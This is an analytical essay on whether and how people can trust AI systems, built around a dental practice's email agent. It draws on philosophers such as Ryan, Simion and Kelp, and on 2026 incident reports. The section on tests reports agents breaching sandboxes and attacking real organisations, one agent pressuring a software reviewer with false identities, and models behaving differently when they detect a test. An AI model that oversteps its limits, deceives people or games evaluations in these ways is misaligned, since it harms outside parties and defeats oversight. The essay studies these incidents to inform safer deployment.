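Suppose the practice's agent ran on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026 (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*). By early October, OpenAI had announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 14 October and had directed users to two newer models, according to *永别了，GPT-5.5* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. At ten emails a day, the practice would have a record of 1,740 emails from the 174 days between those dates.

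With no serious mistakes in 1,740 emails, the manager can be fairly confident that the rate of serious mistakes is below about 1 in 580. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 emails without a serious mistake, or more than eight years of her emails, and the model may be retired before then. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) reports that OpenAI will generally retire models that are two generations old and that GPT-5.6 will leave ChatGPT on 23 December.

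A business whose software calls a model directly is in a better position. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, it kept the model available through its programming interface, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A developer with millions of users also collects a far larger record in 174 days than a dental practice does. But little of that record concerns dental appointments, and users don't report every mistake.

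A model can also change while its name stays the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026) describes an update meant to make one version of GPT-5.5 write more naturally and use fewer long bulleted lists, and OpenAI removed an editing panel from the same version. According to the company's help page, people who continue an old conversation may get different outputs because a newer model now produces the replies. The manager therefore can't rely on the name or the conversation to tell whether she is still using the system she tested.

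*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) proposes a criterion for deciding whether an AI system that has changed is still the same system. This is a version of the old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after sailors have replaced all its planks one by one. The question comes up often for AI systems because developers retrain them to keep them accurate as the world changes.

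On Ferrario's criterion, a system is the same at two times if and only if three things match. It must have the same function, such as predicting credit-risk scores. It must have the same trustworthiness profile, which is the list of standards it has to meet, such as accuracy above 90 per cent. And it must have the same level of trustworthiness, which he writes as τ and which measures how well it meets those standards. In his simplest example accuracy is the only standard, and

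τ = 1 if accuracy is at least 90 per cent,
τ = 0.5 if it is at least 70 but below 90 per cent,
τ = 0 if it is lower.

If the booking agent gets 94 per cent of requests right before an update and 91 per cent after it, τ is 1 both times and it is still the same agent. If another update lowers its success rate to 88 per cent, that agent ceases to exist and a different one takes its place.

For Ferrario, whether two AI systems count as the same doesn't depend on what they are made of. He treats two parcel-sorting machines as identical sorting robots because they meet the same standards equally well, although they use different models. The warehouse's managers, who know that one costs more to maintain, find this hard to accept. If a company adds a new safety standard to its chatbot for a country with stricter laws, the adapted chatbot is a different system, even if both run on the same infrastructure.

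Ferrario's formula doesn't quite fit all of his examples. In one, a bug makes a fitness app's advice worse until engineers replace its model and restore its original level of trustworthiness. The app then has the same function, profile and level as before the bug, so by the formula it is the same app. Ferrario nevertheless concludes that the original did not persist. He remarks that his criteria rely on a continuous path between the two times, which would explain his conclusion, but the formula doesn't include this requirement.

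The criterion is also of limited help to somebody deciding whether to rely on a new version. The practice manager can't know that the new version is the same agent, in Ferrario's sense, until she has measured how trustworthy it is. She would like to argue that the old record still counts because the agent is the same, but once she has made that measurement she hardly needs the old record.

An overall level of accuracy can also hide changes that matter to the manager. Suppose the old version got 6 per cent of requests wrong by misquoting prices, and the new one gets 6 per cent wrong by double-booking patients. If accuracy is the only standard, the two versions count as the same agent, yet her long experience of never having two patients arrive at once is now worthless as evidence. Ferrario could fairly answer that she should have made double-booking a separate standard, but she would have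 to think of it beforehand.

A customer who uses an AI system to handle email might do well to judge a new version like a new graduate of a familiar nursing school, basing the starting estimate on earlier models from the same developer. She could, for instance, count each of the old version's successes as a hundredth of a new one. The rule of succession would then give the new version about a 95 per cent chance of handling its first email well, compared with 99.9 per cent for the old version. There is no formula for the right discount. It should depend on how much the developer changed, which customers often don't know.

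### Whether tests resemble use

Testing could make up for a short record, because developers can run a model thousands of times before anybody depends on it. But the results are only useful if the model behaves in tests as it does in use.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), it found three incidents in which a model reached the real internet from an environment that should have been sealed, and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. That is about one incident in 47,000 runs, but most of those runs were probably no evidence of what a model would do if it could attack a real organisation, because a properly sealed environment gives it no opportunity to. The relevant record is how the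 models behaved once they had reached the internet, which includes these three incidents.

The models in these tests were told they had no internet access, so they at first had reason to treat the real systems as part of the exercise. When signs appeared that the targets were real, each model responded differently. The oldest, Opus 4.7, identified its target as real and continued the attack. Mythos 5 also identified its target as real, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all and continued. A newer research prototype concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Although all three came from one developer, the behaviour of one would have been a poor basis for predicting that of the others.

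Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". The usual worry is that a model will behave better when it detects a test. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong in one in 1,000 ordinary tasks, but in only one in 100,000 tasks that look like tests. The agent would have about a 90 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 tests without a failure. The testers would then put the failure rate at no more than 3 in 10,000, when the rate in ordinary use was 10 in 10,000. More tests of the same kind would not correct this error, because they would only give a more precise estimate of how often the agent fails when a task looks like a test.

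The opposite danger is that a system which has learned to treat tests as harmless may do damage when it mistakes a real situation for a test. Mythos 5, for example, attacked a real organisation after classifying its situation as a simulation. Either danger can arise without any intent to deceive, because the model may have learned to respond differently to different kinds of text.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) came across similar behaviour in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the task and targeted real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false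 identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8 per cent, but that need not be the rate for any single model. AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies the following division.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
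| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Even the 21 per cent is not a good estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous uses. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. However, agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

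The nine runs were also not independent, which makes them weaker evidence of a general tendency than nine separate runs would be. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, and most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity.

AISI says that it can't tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings, or when the agents were treating their targets as real. The incident does refute any claim that these models never deceive people without being told to, since one well-documented case is enough to do so. No number of runs without such deception could prove the claim true.

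AISI's account also gives an example of an outdated record. The institute had judged the risk of giving agents internet access acceptable with earlier generations of models, and acknowledges that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as the models became more capable.

The dental practice's agent has a very different job, so its manager can't use these results to estimate the agent's failure rate. But AISI sees good reason to believe that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. She could check for this by having a test patient insist on a Tuesday morning appointment when Tuesday is full, and seeing whether the agent cancels somebody else's.

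### Looking inside the system

If the engineer has an advantage over the villager because she knows how the bridge works, it seems natural to look inside the AI system too. Durán and Pozzi call this approach transparency. Its supporters hold that seeing how a system produces its outputs gives us reason to believe them.

One method measures how much each input contributes to a decision. Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick applied it to a program that classified people by income. The program classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, even though he had $14,000 in capital gains and only 2.1 per cent of people with gains above $10,000 have low incomes. The analysis found that his marital status, relationships and education contributed most to this result, though somebody might have suspected his ethnicity or country of origin.

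This is a modest version of what the bridge formula provides. If the practice manager knew that her agent's bookings depended on the calendar and the patient's request, but not on the patient's surname, she could apply its record to patients whose surnames it had never encountered.

Durán and Pozzi object that the tool that explains the system may itself be wrong or biased, perhaps even in favour of the company that supplies it. To check the tool we would need a second tool, then a third to check the second. We could continue until we reach something simple enough for people to examine directly, but that may take too many steps to be worth doing. Otherwise, we have to trust one of the tools without checking it.

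It seems we can test at least some explanations against a program's behaviour without a second tool. If a tool reports that a man's marital status influenced the program's decision, we can change his marital status in the input, run the program again and see whether the decision changes. But each test covers only one case, and a large language model has far too many possible inputs to check them all this way.

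Durán and Pozzi also object that we can see how a system reached an answer and still have no reason to believe it. A tool might show that a program classified a mole as melanoma because the mole was asymmetrical and more than 6 millimetres across, but a doctor would still need to know whether those features indicate melanoma. Durán and Pozzi give another example, a network that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with a reported accuracy of about 95 per cent. Learning that it relied on the curve of the mouth would not help anyone understand crime, or give a judge a reason to act on its output.

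This objection is weaker if the aim is only to predict what the system will do. Someone who knows that the network relies on the curve of the mouth can predict which faces it will get wrong, and so has an excellent reason not to use it. Transparency often helps more with finding such faults than with ruling them out, because an inspector who finds nothing wrong in a very large model may have missed something.

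### Relying on a system nobody understands

People relied on aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked. Similarly, according to computational reliabilism, which Durán and Nico Formanek first developed for computer simulations, we can be justified in believing an opaque AI system's outputs if a reliable process produces them. A process counts as reliable if it gives scientifically sound outputs more often than not.

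Since nobody can observe reliability directly, the theory relies on indicators of it. Some are technical, such as how well the developers collected their data and whether they tested the system with suitable methods. Others concern the science that went into the system, for example whether a medical system learned from reputable journals. A third group concerns how other experts examine and dispute the system's results.

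A system from the company BenevolentAI identified the drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for the effects of COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and BenevolentAI's team agreed to be cautious about recommending it for those patients. Durán and Pozzi think that disputes of this kind strengthen the justification for believing a system's outputs, because they help to establish which errors are tolerable and whether the system's assumptions are sound. They also see an advantage in the indicators coming from separate sources, since a fault in one need not affect the others.

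Under computational reliabilism, relying on a new AI system is much like employing a newly qualified nurse. Indicators of reliability can justify some reliance before the system has any record of its own, but they may no longer apply if the developer replaces the model.

Durán and Pozzi raise the problem of rare but disastrous failures. A system that diagnoses cancer might usually be right but tell one patient with a tumour that she is healthy. It is still reliable by the theory's definition, but are her doctors still entitled to rely on it? The theory's standard of "more often than not" is too low here, since a system that was right 51 per cent of the time would meet it. The standard should rise with the possible loss, as Coleman's condition implies.

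A single failure can reveal more than a small change in the success rate, so even a high standard for that rate would not settle whether to trust the system. If the system fails on a patient with a common tumour and a clear scan, the failure may be a one-off. If it fails on a patient with a rare tumour that was missing from the training data, the doctors have reason to expect the same mistake with every similar patient and should immediately stop using the system for them.

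Doctors will also rarely have all the relevant indicators. Durán and Pozzi call this "the tyranny of the few", because the available ones may have too much influence. A developer can easily publish an impressive accuracy figure and say little about where the data behind it came from. Nobody has worked out how many indicators would be enough.

### What record would count

The practice manager can get better evidence than her 1,740 emails alone provide by recording which version of the model wrote each reply, along with the instructions, tools and stored notes it was using. She can then tell which results still apply after a change. She should also have someone check a random sample of the replies instead of waiting for complaints, because a patient who receives the wrong price may never find out. Since these are replies to real patients, she doesn't have to wonder whether the agent would have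 behaved differently outside a test.

When a new version arrives, she can run it on the old emails before letting it answer any new ones. An AI system is easier to test this way than a person, because copies of a model could answer 30,000 saved emails very quickly. She should run some of the emails many times, because sampling can make the answers vary, and change the wording of others. She should also add the impossible requests and attempted frauds that were missing from the original record.

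The limiting factor is checking the replies, since a person who spent a minute on each would need 500 hours to check 30,000. Bosch and colleagues cite research on this problem in software engineering, where AI systems produce code faster than people can review it. Old emails also don't show how patients would react to what the agent writes. If the new version is slightly curt, real patients may send angrier emails than any in the collection.

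For the worst failures, the manager would do better not to depend on a record of the model's behaviour at all. Bosch and colleagues found that containment is one of four ways organisations establish trust in these systems, and they mention designs that treat the model as untrusted and build safeguards around it. AISI similarly concluded after its incident that good containment should not rely on the model to stay within its limits. If the practice's agent has no access to the full patient list, the manager doesn't need to estimate how often a fraudster could persuade it to send the list out, but she does need to check the access settings, and recheck them whenever the supplier changes the software.

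## Whether an AI system can be trustworthy or only reliable

Suppose the practice manager takes all these precautions and learns how often her booking agent makes mistakes, and with which kinds of email. Many philosophers would say that she then knows how far she can rely on the agent, and that it makes no sense to ask whether the agent is also trustworthy. Others think the question makes sense but disagree about what would make the agent trustworthy.

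The dispute matters outside philosophy because "trustworthy AI" has become an official aim. In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI recommended in its guidelines that everyone and everything involved in an AI system be trustworthy, including the technology itself. If the sceptics are right, engineers could not make the technology trustworthy.

### The sceptical argument

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI systems but cannot properly trust them.

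1. To trust someone is to rely on them and to expect them to act out of goodwill or because they ought to.
2. AI systems have no goodwill, and they cannot be responsible for what they do.
3. So people can rely on AI systems but cannot properly trust them.
4. Nothing is worthy of trust unless people can properly trust it.
5. So AI systems are not trustworthy, however reliable they are.

Ryan accepts that AI systems meet several conditions for trust. The manager can be confident that her agent will book appointments, think it competent to do so, and be vulnerable to its mistakes. These conditions are enough for what he calls the rational account of trust, which is very close to the expectation view and treats trust as a prediction, ignoring motives. But Ryan thinks this account describes only reliance, because it leaves out the possibility of betrayal.

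He discusses an example from Tavani, who imagines owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. Tavani has to get his wife to hospital and tells the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers, and resists when he tries to take control. Tavani feels let down, but he admits it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its program left it no freedom to do anything else.

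In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) also concludes that AI systems can be relied on but not trusted. He compares a burglar with a patient. The burglar has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday for a month, and relies on her to do so again. The patient has a chronic illness and is confident that his doctor of fifteen years can relieve a new pain. Both rely on somebody, but only the patient trusts the person he relies on. Hatherley thinks an AI system cannot be trusted in this way because it has no motives and cannot bear obligations. He compares trusting one to trusting the sun to rise in the east. If a diagnostic program missed a disease and the patient died, people would blame the designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital, but not the program.

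Hatherley worries that if a program becomes more accurate than doctors, doctors will have to defer to it, and patients will depend for important judgements on something they can't trust. A kind doctor could still explain the diagnosis, but the patient would no longer be relying on her judgement.

### How strong the premises are

The first premise is controversial even when applied to people, since several theories of trust require neither goodwill nor obligation. To support it, Ryan borrows Onora O'Neill's point that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is but may still differ about whether to trust him. This is good evidence that trust is more than an estimate of reliability, but weaker evidence that what it adds concerns motives. Two homeowners may agree that a builder is 90 per cent likely to finish the job, yet only one may be willing to stop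 checking on him. They could differ in the same way about a piece of software.

The second premise is more plausible. Ryan says that programmers may give an AI system something like motives, but the system cannot feel satisfaction or suffering, so nothing matters to it. He limits his argument to "narrow" AI, built for specific tasks, and describes its emotional reactions as pre-defined responses. Today's language models fit that description badly, since they handle a wide range of tasks and their developers train them instead of writing out their responses. But a wide range of abilities is not evidence of feeling, and a system that writes sympathetic emails may still not care about the people who receive them.

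Hatherley's claim that AI systems have no motives seems too strong. The agent that used false identities to pressure a software reviewer in AISI's tests was pursuing a goal in at least some sense. But an agent can pursue a goal without having goodwill or being responsible for its actions.

Ryan also warns that calling AI systems trustworthy could help companies avoid blame. If a fault in a self-driving car's software caused a crash, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to disclaim responsibility on the grounds that the car made its own decisions. Ryan is right about this, but the manufacturer's responsibility doesn't show that the car couldn't be trustworthy. Someone can call a guide dog trustworthy and still blame the school that trained it if the dog leads its owner into traffic.

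Both sceptics would prefer to talk about "reliable AI". The phrase doesn't imply goodwill, but it also doesn't specify what the system should reliably do. A booking agent that always gives the worst appointments to patients who make spelling mistakes is reliable in doing so. To say what is wrong with it, we need some idea of what a booking agent *ought* to do, and it is hard to see where that idea could come from if AI systems have no obligations.

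### Obligations from functions

Simion and Kelp define trustworthiness in general as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. They argue that a thing with a function, such as an AI system, has obligations even if it has no mind. They offer this account as an improvement on the many published lists that describe trustworthy AI as safe, just, explainable and so on, because those lists don't explain why each item belongs on them.

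A thing can get its function from its designer's intentions or from the history of its kind. The function of a heart is to pump blood because earlier hearts did so, which kept our ancestors alive and helps explain why hearts still exist. A heart that beats at the wrong rate is malfunctioning, although nobody designed it. Most knives get their function from both sources, since their makers intend them to cut and people keep making knives because earlier ones cut well. Simion and Kelp call a function that comes from history "etiological" and hold that it overrides the designed function when the two conflict.

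They apply this to a cancer diagnosis program whose flawed design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest and most common tumours. Suppose a hospital uses it on 1,000 patients with tumours, 800 with common ones and 200 with rare ones. The program finds 190 of the rare tumours and none of the common ones. Its success rate is 95 per cent judged by its design, but only 19 per cent judged by what hospitals want from such programs.

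Simion and Kelp use the flawed program to argue against Hawley's view that trustworthiness means avoiding unfulfilled commitments. A program can't literally commit itself to anything, but one might say that its design sets its commitments. The flawed program would then be as trustworthy as one that also recognises common tumours, because each does what its design requires. This would be true even if the designers had programmed it to crash whenever it encountered a common tumour.

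Hawley could appeal to meta-commitments and say that any cancer-diagnosing program is committed to having a design that covers common tumours. Simion and Kelp reply that this wider commitment has no source, because designs belong to particular programs and not to the general kind "cancer-diagnosing program". Their own account bases the obligations of such programs on their history. These programs still exist partly because they recognise tumours, so one that misses the common ones fails in its obligations even when it works exactly as its designers intended.

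The flawed program's own results are evidence of how it will perform. The successes of other programs also help determine what it ought to do, a role that history does not have on the track-record view.

This creates a difficulty about new kinds of system. The first cancer-diagnosing program had no predecessors, so it apparently had only a design function. If its designers had left out common tumours, it would still have counted as trustworthy. Simion and Kelp could answer that it belonged to an older kind, such as tests for cancer, whose history covers common tumours. That seems sensible, but the verdict then depends on how we classify the system. A language model that one person uses to check a rash and another uses to write a wedding speech is much harder to classify than a program that reads scans.

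Simion and Kelp's account helps explain why different systems need different features. They think a program that scores loan applicants should be explainable, because people who are refused a mortgage need to know why in order to improve their scores. They think a diagnostic program need not explain much to patients, who couldn't understand a complicated diagnosis. But a patient who can't follow the details may still need her doctor to follow them before she agrees to surgery.

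### Trustworthy for whom

Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, accepts that functions can create obligations but asks which functions matter. A cancer-diagnosing program's function is to represent accurately whether a patient has a tumour, while the function of YouTube's recommendation system is to keep people watching and so bring in advertising revenue. Research has linked YouTube's system to the spread of conspiracy-theory videos. If functions of every sort count, the system could be maximally trustworthy just by keeping people watching, whatever it shows them. Carter considers this result unacceptable.

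If only functions of representing things accurately counted towards trustworthiness, a system that promotes conspiracy theories couldn't be trustworthy. But neither could AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system that writes computer programs, since its function is to produce useful code. Carter sees no reason to put the two systems in the same class.

Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reply that every function counts. They accept that if YouTube's system is strongly disposed to keep people watching, it is trustworthy when it comes to doing that. It is not trustworthy when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, because that isn't its function. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member, who promptly carries out a killing when his boss orders one. Moral norms apply to the people who use the system and may give them reason to change it or stop using it, but don't affect how trustworthy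 it is.

This reply uses the three-part form of trust well, but it is less satisfying when we ask who is doing the trusting. The boss can trust the gang member, but the victim has no reason to. Likewise, suppose the supplier of the dental practice's agent designed it to sell as many tooth-whitening treatments as possible, and similar agents have survived because they do this well. The supplier could trust it to sell whitening, but a patient who asks it whether she needs whitening should not trust its answer, and the label "trustworthy AI" would mislead her.

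Kelp and Simion consider a repair that derives a system's obligations from the norms that should govern the social practices it takes part in. An agent that advises patients would then be subject to norms about advising patients. They object that machines have also taken over human roles in factories, and that it is implausible that moral norms apply to those machines. But a sales agent that answers a patient's question differs from a welding robot, because the patient is relying on the agent to consider her interests. It should be possible to hold the agent to a standard of honest advice without blaming it for falling short.

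### Whether a function creates a real obligation

Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, credits Simion and Kelp with a unified explanation of why trustworthy AI has the features it does. According to their reply, however, he doubts that having a function obliges a system to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion answer that the obligation applies only when the system is working normally in normal conditions. A navigation device that is never installed in a car therefore doesn't violate any obligation, even though it guides no one.

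This answer narrows the obligation but doesn't show that there is one. A doctor who says that a heart ought to beat about seventy times a minute is stating a standard, not making a demand, and she wouldn't blame the heart for beating faster. Hatherley means a demand when he says that AI systems can't have obligations, because he thinks that anyone who has an obligation is to blame for failing to meet it. Simion and Kelp need only a standard. Both sides can therefore be right about AI systems and still disagree about whether meeting a standard is enough for trustworthiness.

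In *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), as Kelp and Simion reconstruct it, Fei Song argues that if AI systems can be trustworthy, we must be able to trust them and so be betrayed by them, which seems wrong. Kelp and Simion reply that AI systems may be able to betray us. Nobody has a right to the leftovers of a colleague who brings too much lunch, but an AI system's function does create a standard, they argue, so we can expect things *of* the system as well as predict what it will do.

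The betrayal Ryan had in mind involves a person who could have kept faith and didn't. If betrayal required only falling below a standard, a blunt knife could betray a cook. Perhaps it can in Nguyen's sense, by failing as a part of what the cook was doing.

Kelp and Simion also appeal to ordinary language. People say that they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old one, which hasn't passed a safety test in years. Sceptics who hold that nobody can trust a car have to explain why so many people are mistaken. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design* suggests that calling a technology trustworthy indirectly expresses a belief about the people and processes behind it. This explanation works for a new car but is less convincing for the neighbour's, because someone who distrusts that car is probably thinking about its brakes.

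Kelp and Simion also argue that we need a theory on which AI systems can be trustworthy, because some of them diagnose certain cancers much better than doctors do, and people who don't trust them may refuse to rely on them. That risk is a good reason to tell patients how accurate the systems are. It gives little support to a theory of trustworthiness, because a theory could persuade patients to rely on the systems and still be false.

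### A minimal kind of mind

Another reply to the sceptics is that AI systems have enough of a mind to be trusted. Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, bases this reply on intentionality, the property of being about something or directed at it. A belief about Paris has original intentionality because its meaning doesn't depend on anything else, whereas a street map of Paris has derived intentionality because it represents the city only through the people who make and use it. Chen argues that AI systems can have at least derived intentionality, since people design and use them for human purposes.

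Chen also points out that people increasingly build their plans around AI systems and would suffer if those systems failed. He concedes that vulnerability alone isn't enough for trust, since people are vulnerable to tornadoes but don't resent them. But he thinks that the more vulnerable we become to systems whose states are directed at things in the world, the more likely we are to feel betrayed when they fail.

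That may be true, but it doesn't show that the feeling would be appropriate. Derived intentionality is very common. Even a shopping list has it, but a shopper who left milk off the list would have no good reason to feel betrayed by it. Durán and Pozzi describe a similar argument from Starke and colleagues, who attribute a weak form of agency to AI systems. Their example is the Berlin key, which people can't remove from the lock without locking the door. They argue that if the key counts as an agent because it helps to keep the door locked, an AI system can count as one too. The comparison seems to support the sceptics, because a kind of agency that keys have is unlikely to be what makes people trustworthy.

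A more promising part of Chen's account is trust-responsiveness, "a disposition to prove reliable under the trust of others" (quoted in Durán and Pozzi). Chen discusses training AI agents by rewarding them for responding to trust in this way. His proposal resembles Karen Jones's idea that trustworthy people respond to being counted on.

Suppose developers trained the dental practice's agent so that, when a patient writes that she has taken unpaid leave for her appointment, it checks the date twice and warns her at once if the dentist is ill. Ryan would say that the agent isn't moved by her dependence, because nothing matters to it. Even so, its behaviour, unlike a clock's, depends on hers, which gives her a reason to tell it how much the appointment matters. For someone deciding what to expect, this is much of what makes responsiveness in people useful. But the manager would still have to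 test whether the agent responds to dependence in general or only to phrases from its training.

Chen also considers the view that we should distrust AI systems by default, and has some sympathy with it where the systems make injustice worse. His example is the software some judges and parole officers use to predict reoffending, which has shown bias against certain marginalised groups. A defendant with an unfairly high score would surely say that he distrusts the software, not just that he declines to rely on it. He can't decline, since the judge relies on it regardless. A sceptic can reply that the defendant actually distrusts the court, or the company that sold the software.

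### Reliance without monitoring

Andrea Ferrario and co-authors give an account of trust that avoids questions about minds and obligations. Durán and Pozzi illustrate this account with a doctor who starts using a system that recommends treatments. At first she checks its performance and keeps revising her opinion of it. After enough good results she regards it as reliable, and eventually she relies on it without looking for further evidence, which Ferrario and co-authors call simple trust. If she also believes that the system is trustworthy, she has "paradigmatic" trust, the most complete form.

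Simple trust is an attitude of the doctor's, so it doesn't depend on whether the system has goodwill. It resembles the game theorists' idea of trust as reduced monitoring and Nguyen's idea of trust as an unquestioning attitude, which people can clearly have towards software.

Durán and Pozzi question whether simple trust is more than reliance, because we often rely on things without constantly revising our beliefs about them. Most people, for example, rely on their kitchen floor and haven't examined it for years. Ferrario and co-authors could accept that we trust floors in this sense, but their account would then no longer capture the difference that Ryan and Hatherley care about. It might still describe something important about how people use AI systems.

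It also describes a kind of trust that people should often avoid. Suppose the manager stops checking her agent's replies after six good months, and the supplier then installs a new model that misquotes the price in one reply out of twenty. At ten emails a day, the agent will send about fifteen wrong prices in the next thirty days. Checking one reply a day would give her a 79 per cent chance of catching at least one of them. Without checking, she would trust the agent as much as she did before the change, but she would no longer have good grounds to.

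### Trusting the people behind the system

Philip Nickel's account, which Durán and Pozzi also describe, starts from the discretion that people give to AI systems. Suppose a hospital has a program that estimates how likely patients are to need intensive care after surgery. One surgeon treats its estimate as a second opinion, while another lets it decide whether to reserve a bed, which gives it some of the authority he used to have. On Nickel's view, the second surgeon trusts the program if he both predicts that it will work well and expects it to work as it *should*, given its purpose.

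Nickel thinks that the program's designers and developers, not the program itself, have an obligation to make it work well, and that the surgeon trusts them through the program. This account keeps the normative side of trust without requiring anyone to blame software. But Durán and Pozzi object that it leaves unclear what the surgeon is trusting. If the people who made the program are the ones responsible for it, perhaps he trusts only them.

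Margit Sutrop accepts that conclusion and holds that when we speak of trusting AI, we really mean trusting the people and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. Ryan agrees that such trust makes sense. He says eBay users rely on its website to work and on its algorithms to suggest related products, but they can trust only the company and the people in it.

Durán and Pozzi point out that developers can't always foresee what a system that learns will do. Honest and careful people can therefore produce a system that misbehaves, and untrustworthy people can produce one that works well. A hospital might think a software company exaggerates all its claims, but test one of its programs on 50,000 of the hospital's own scans and find that it works extremely well. The hospital would then have good reason to depend on the program, despite having little reason to trust the company. Even if the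 company went bankrupt, leaving nobody to answer for the program, the test results would still be good evidence about the version the hospital tested.

Trusting an AI system's makers instead of the system itself helps more with deciding whom to blame than with predicting what the system will do. The makers matter to prediction mainly when they can change the system, or when customers have to rely on the makers' claims about how it performs.

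Song proposes that trustworthy AI requires both that the technology is reliable and that the other agents involved are trustworthy. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some groups unjustly even if every person in it has goodwill and every machine is reliable. For instance, a well-meaning clinic might use an accurate booking system that works only online, which would exclude patients without internet access. Trustworthy people would presumably try to fix this once they noticed it, but the patients could not safely assume that they had noticed.

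In *AI and Trust*, Schneier argues that we regularly confuse interpersonal trust, which we give to friends, with social trust, which we give to strangers and services. Because AI systems converse with us, he expects people to mistake these services for friends and forget the companies behind them. He also expects those companies to take advantage of the mistake. Someone who tells a chatbot about her debts may feel that she is confiding in a friend, when she is giving information to a business that may want to sell her a loan.

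*Trust in Medical AI* proposes separating trust between people from trust between people and AI systems, while recognising that the two share a core of reliance, ethical principles and vulnerability. This is a reasonable way to organise the subject, but it will not by itself prevent the confusion that worries Schneier, because a lonely person talking to a friendly chatbot is unlikely to ask which kind of trust she has.

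### What carries over to artificial agents

These accounts have different consequences for the expectation view of trust and the track-record view of trustworthiness.

| What trust in an AI system is said to involve | Does the expectation view carry over? | Does the track-record view carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill or responsibility, which AI systems lack | No, since predicting a system's behaviour is only reliance | No, since a record supports only reliance |
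| Obligations that come from functions | Only if "expected" means what the function requires | As evidence, and the history of the kind helps to set the obligations |
| Derived intentionality and responsiveness to trust | In part, since the system must also respond to trust | As evidence, if it includes cases where people made their dependence clear |
| Reliance without monitoring | Nearly, since the truster must also stop checking | As a reason to stop checking, not as a definition |
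| Discretion granted to the system | In part, since the truster also expects it to work as it should | As evidence about both the system and its makers |
| Trust in the makers | Only for the makers | As evidence, but mainly through the makers' own conduct |

None of these accounts equates trustworthiness with a good record, though several treat one as important evidence of it. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* asks what justifies a doctor in believing that a system for predicting sepsis is trustworthy. That question arises whichever account is true, and the system's past predictions are an obvious source of evidence.

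The practice manager would collect much the same evidence about her agent on any of these accounts. If she thinks she is trusting the supplier, she should also find out whether it announces changes to the model and how it has handled complaints. The accounts differ more about what she can say when the agent sends a patient to the wrong clinic. Simion and Kelp would let her say that the agent failed to do what it ought to have done. Ryan would let her say only that the agent disappointed her, and would direct her complaint to the supplier. Simion and Kelp could direct it there too, since an agent that fails in its obligations still can't apologise to the patient or compensate her.
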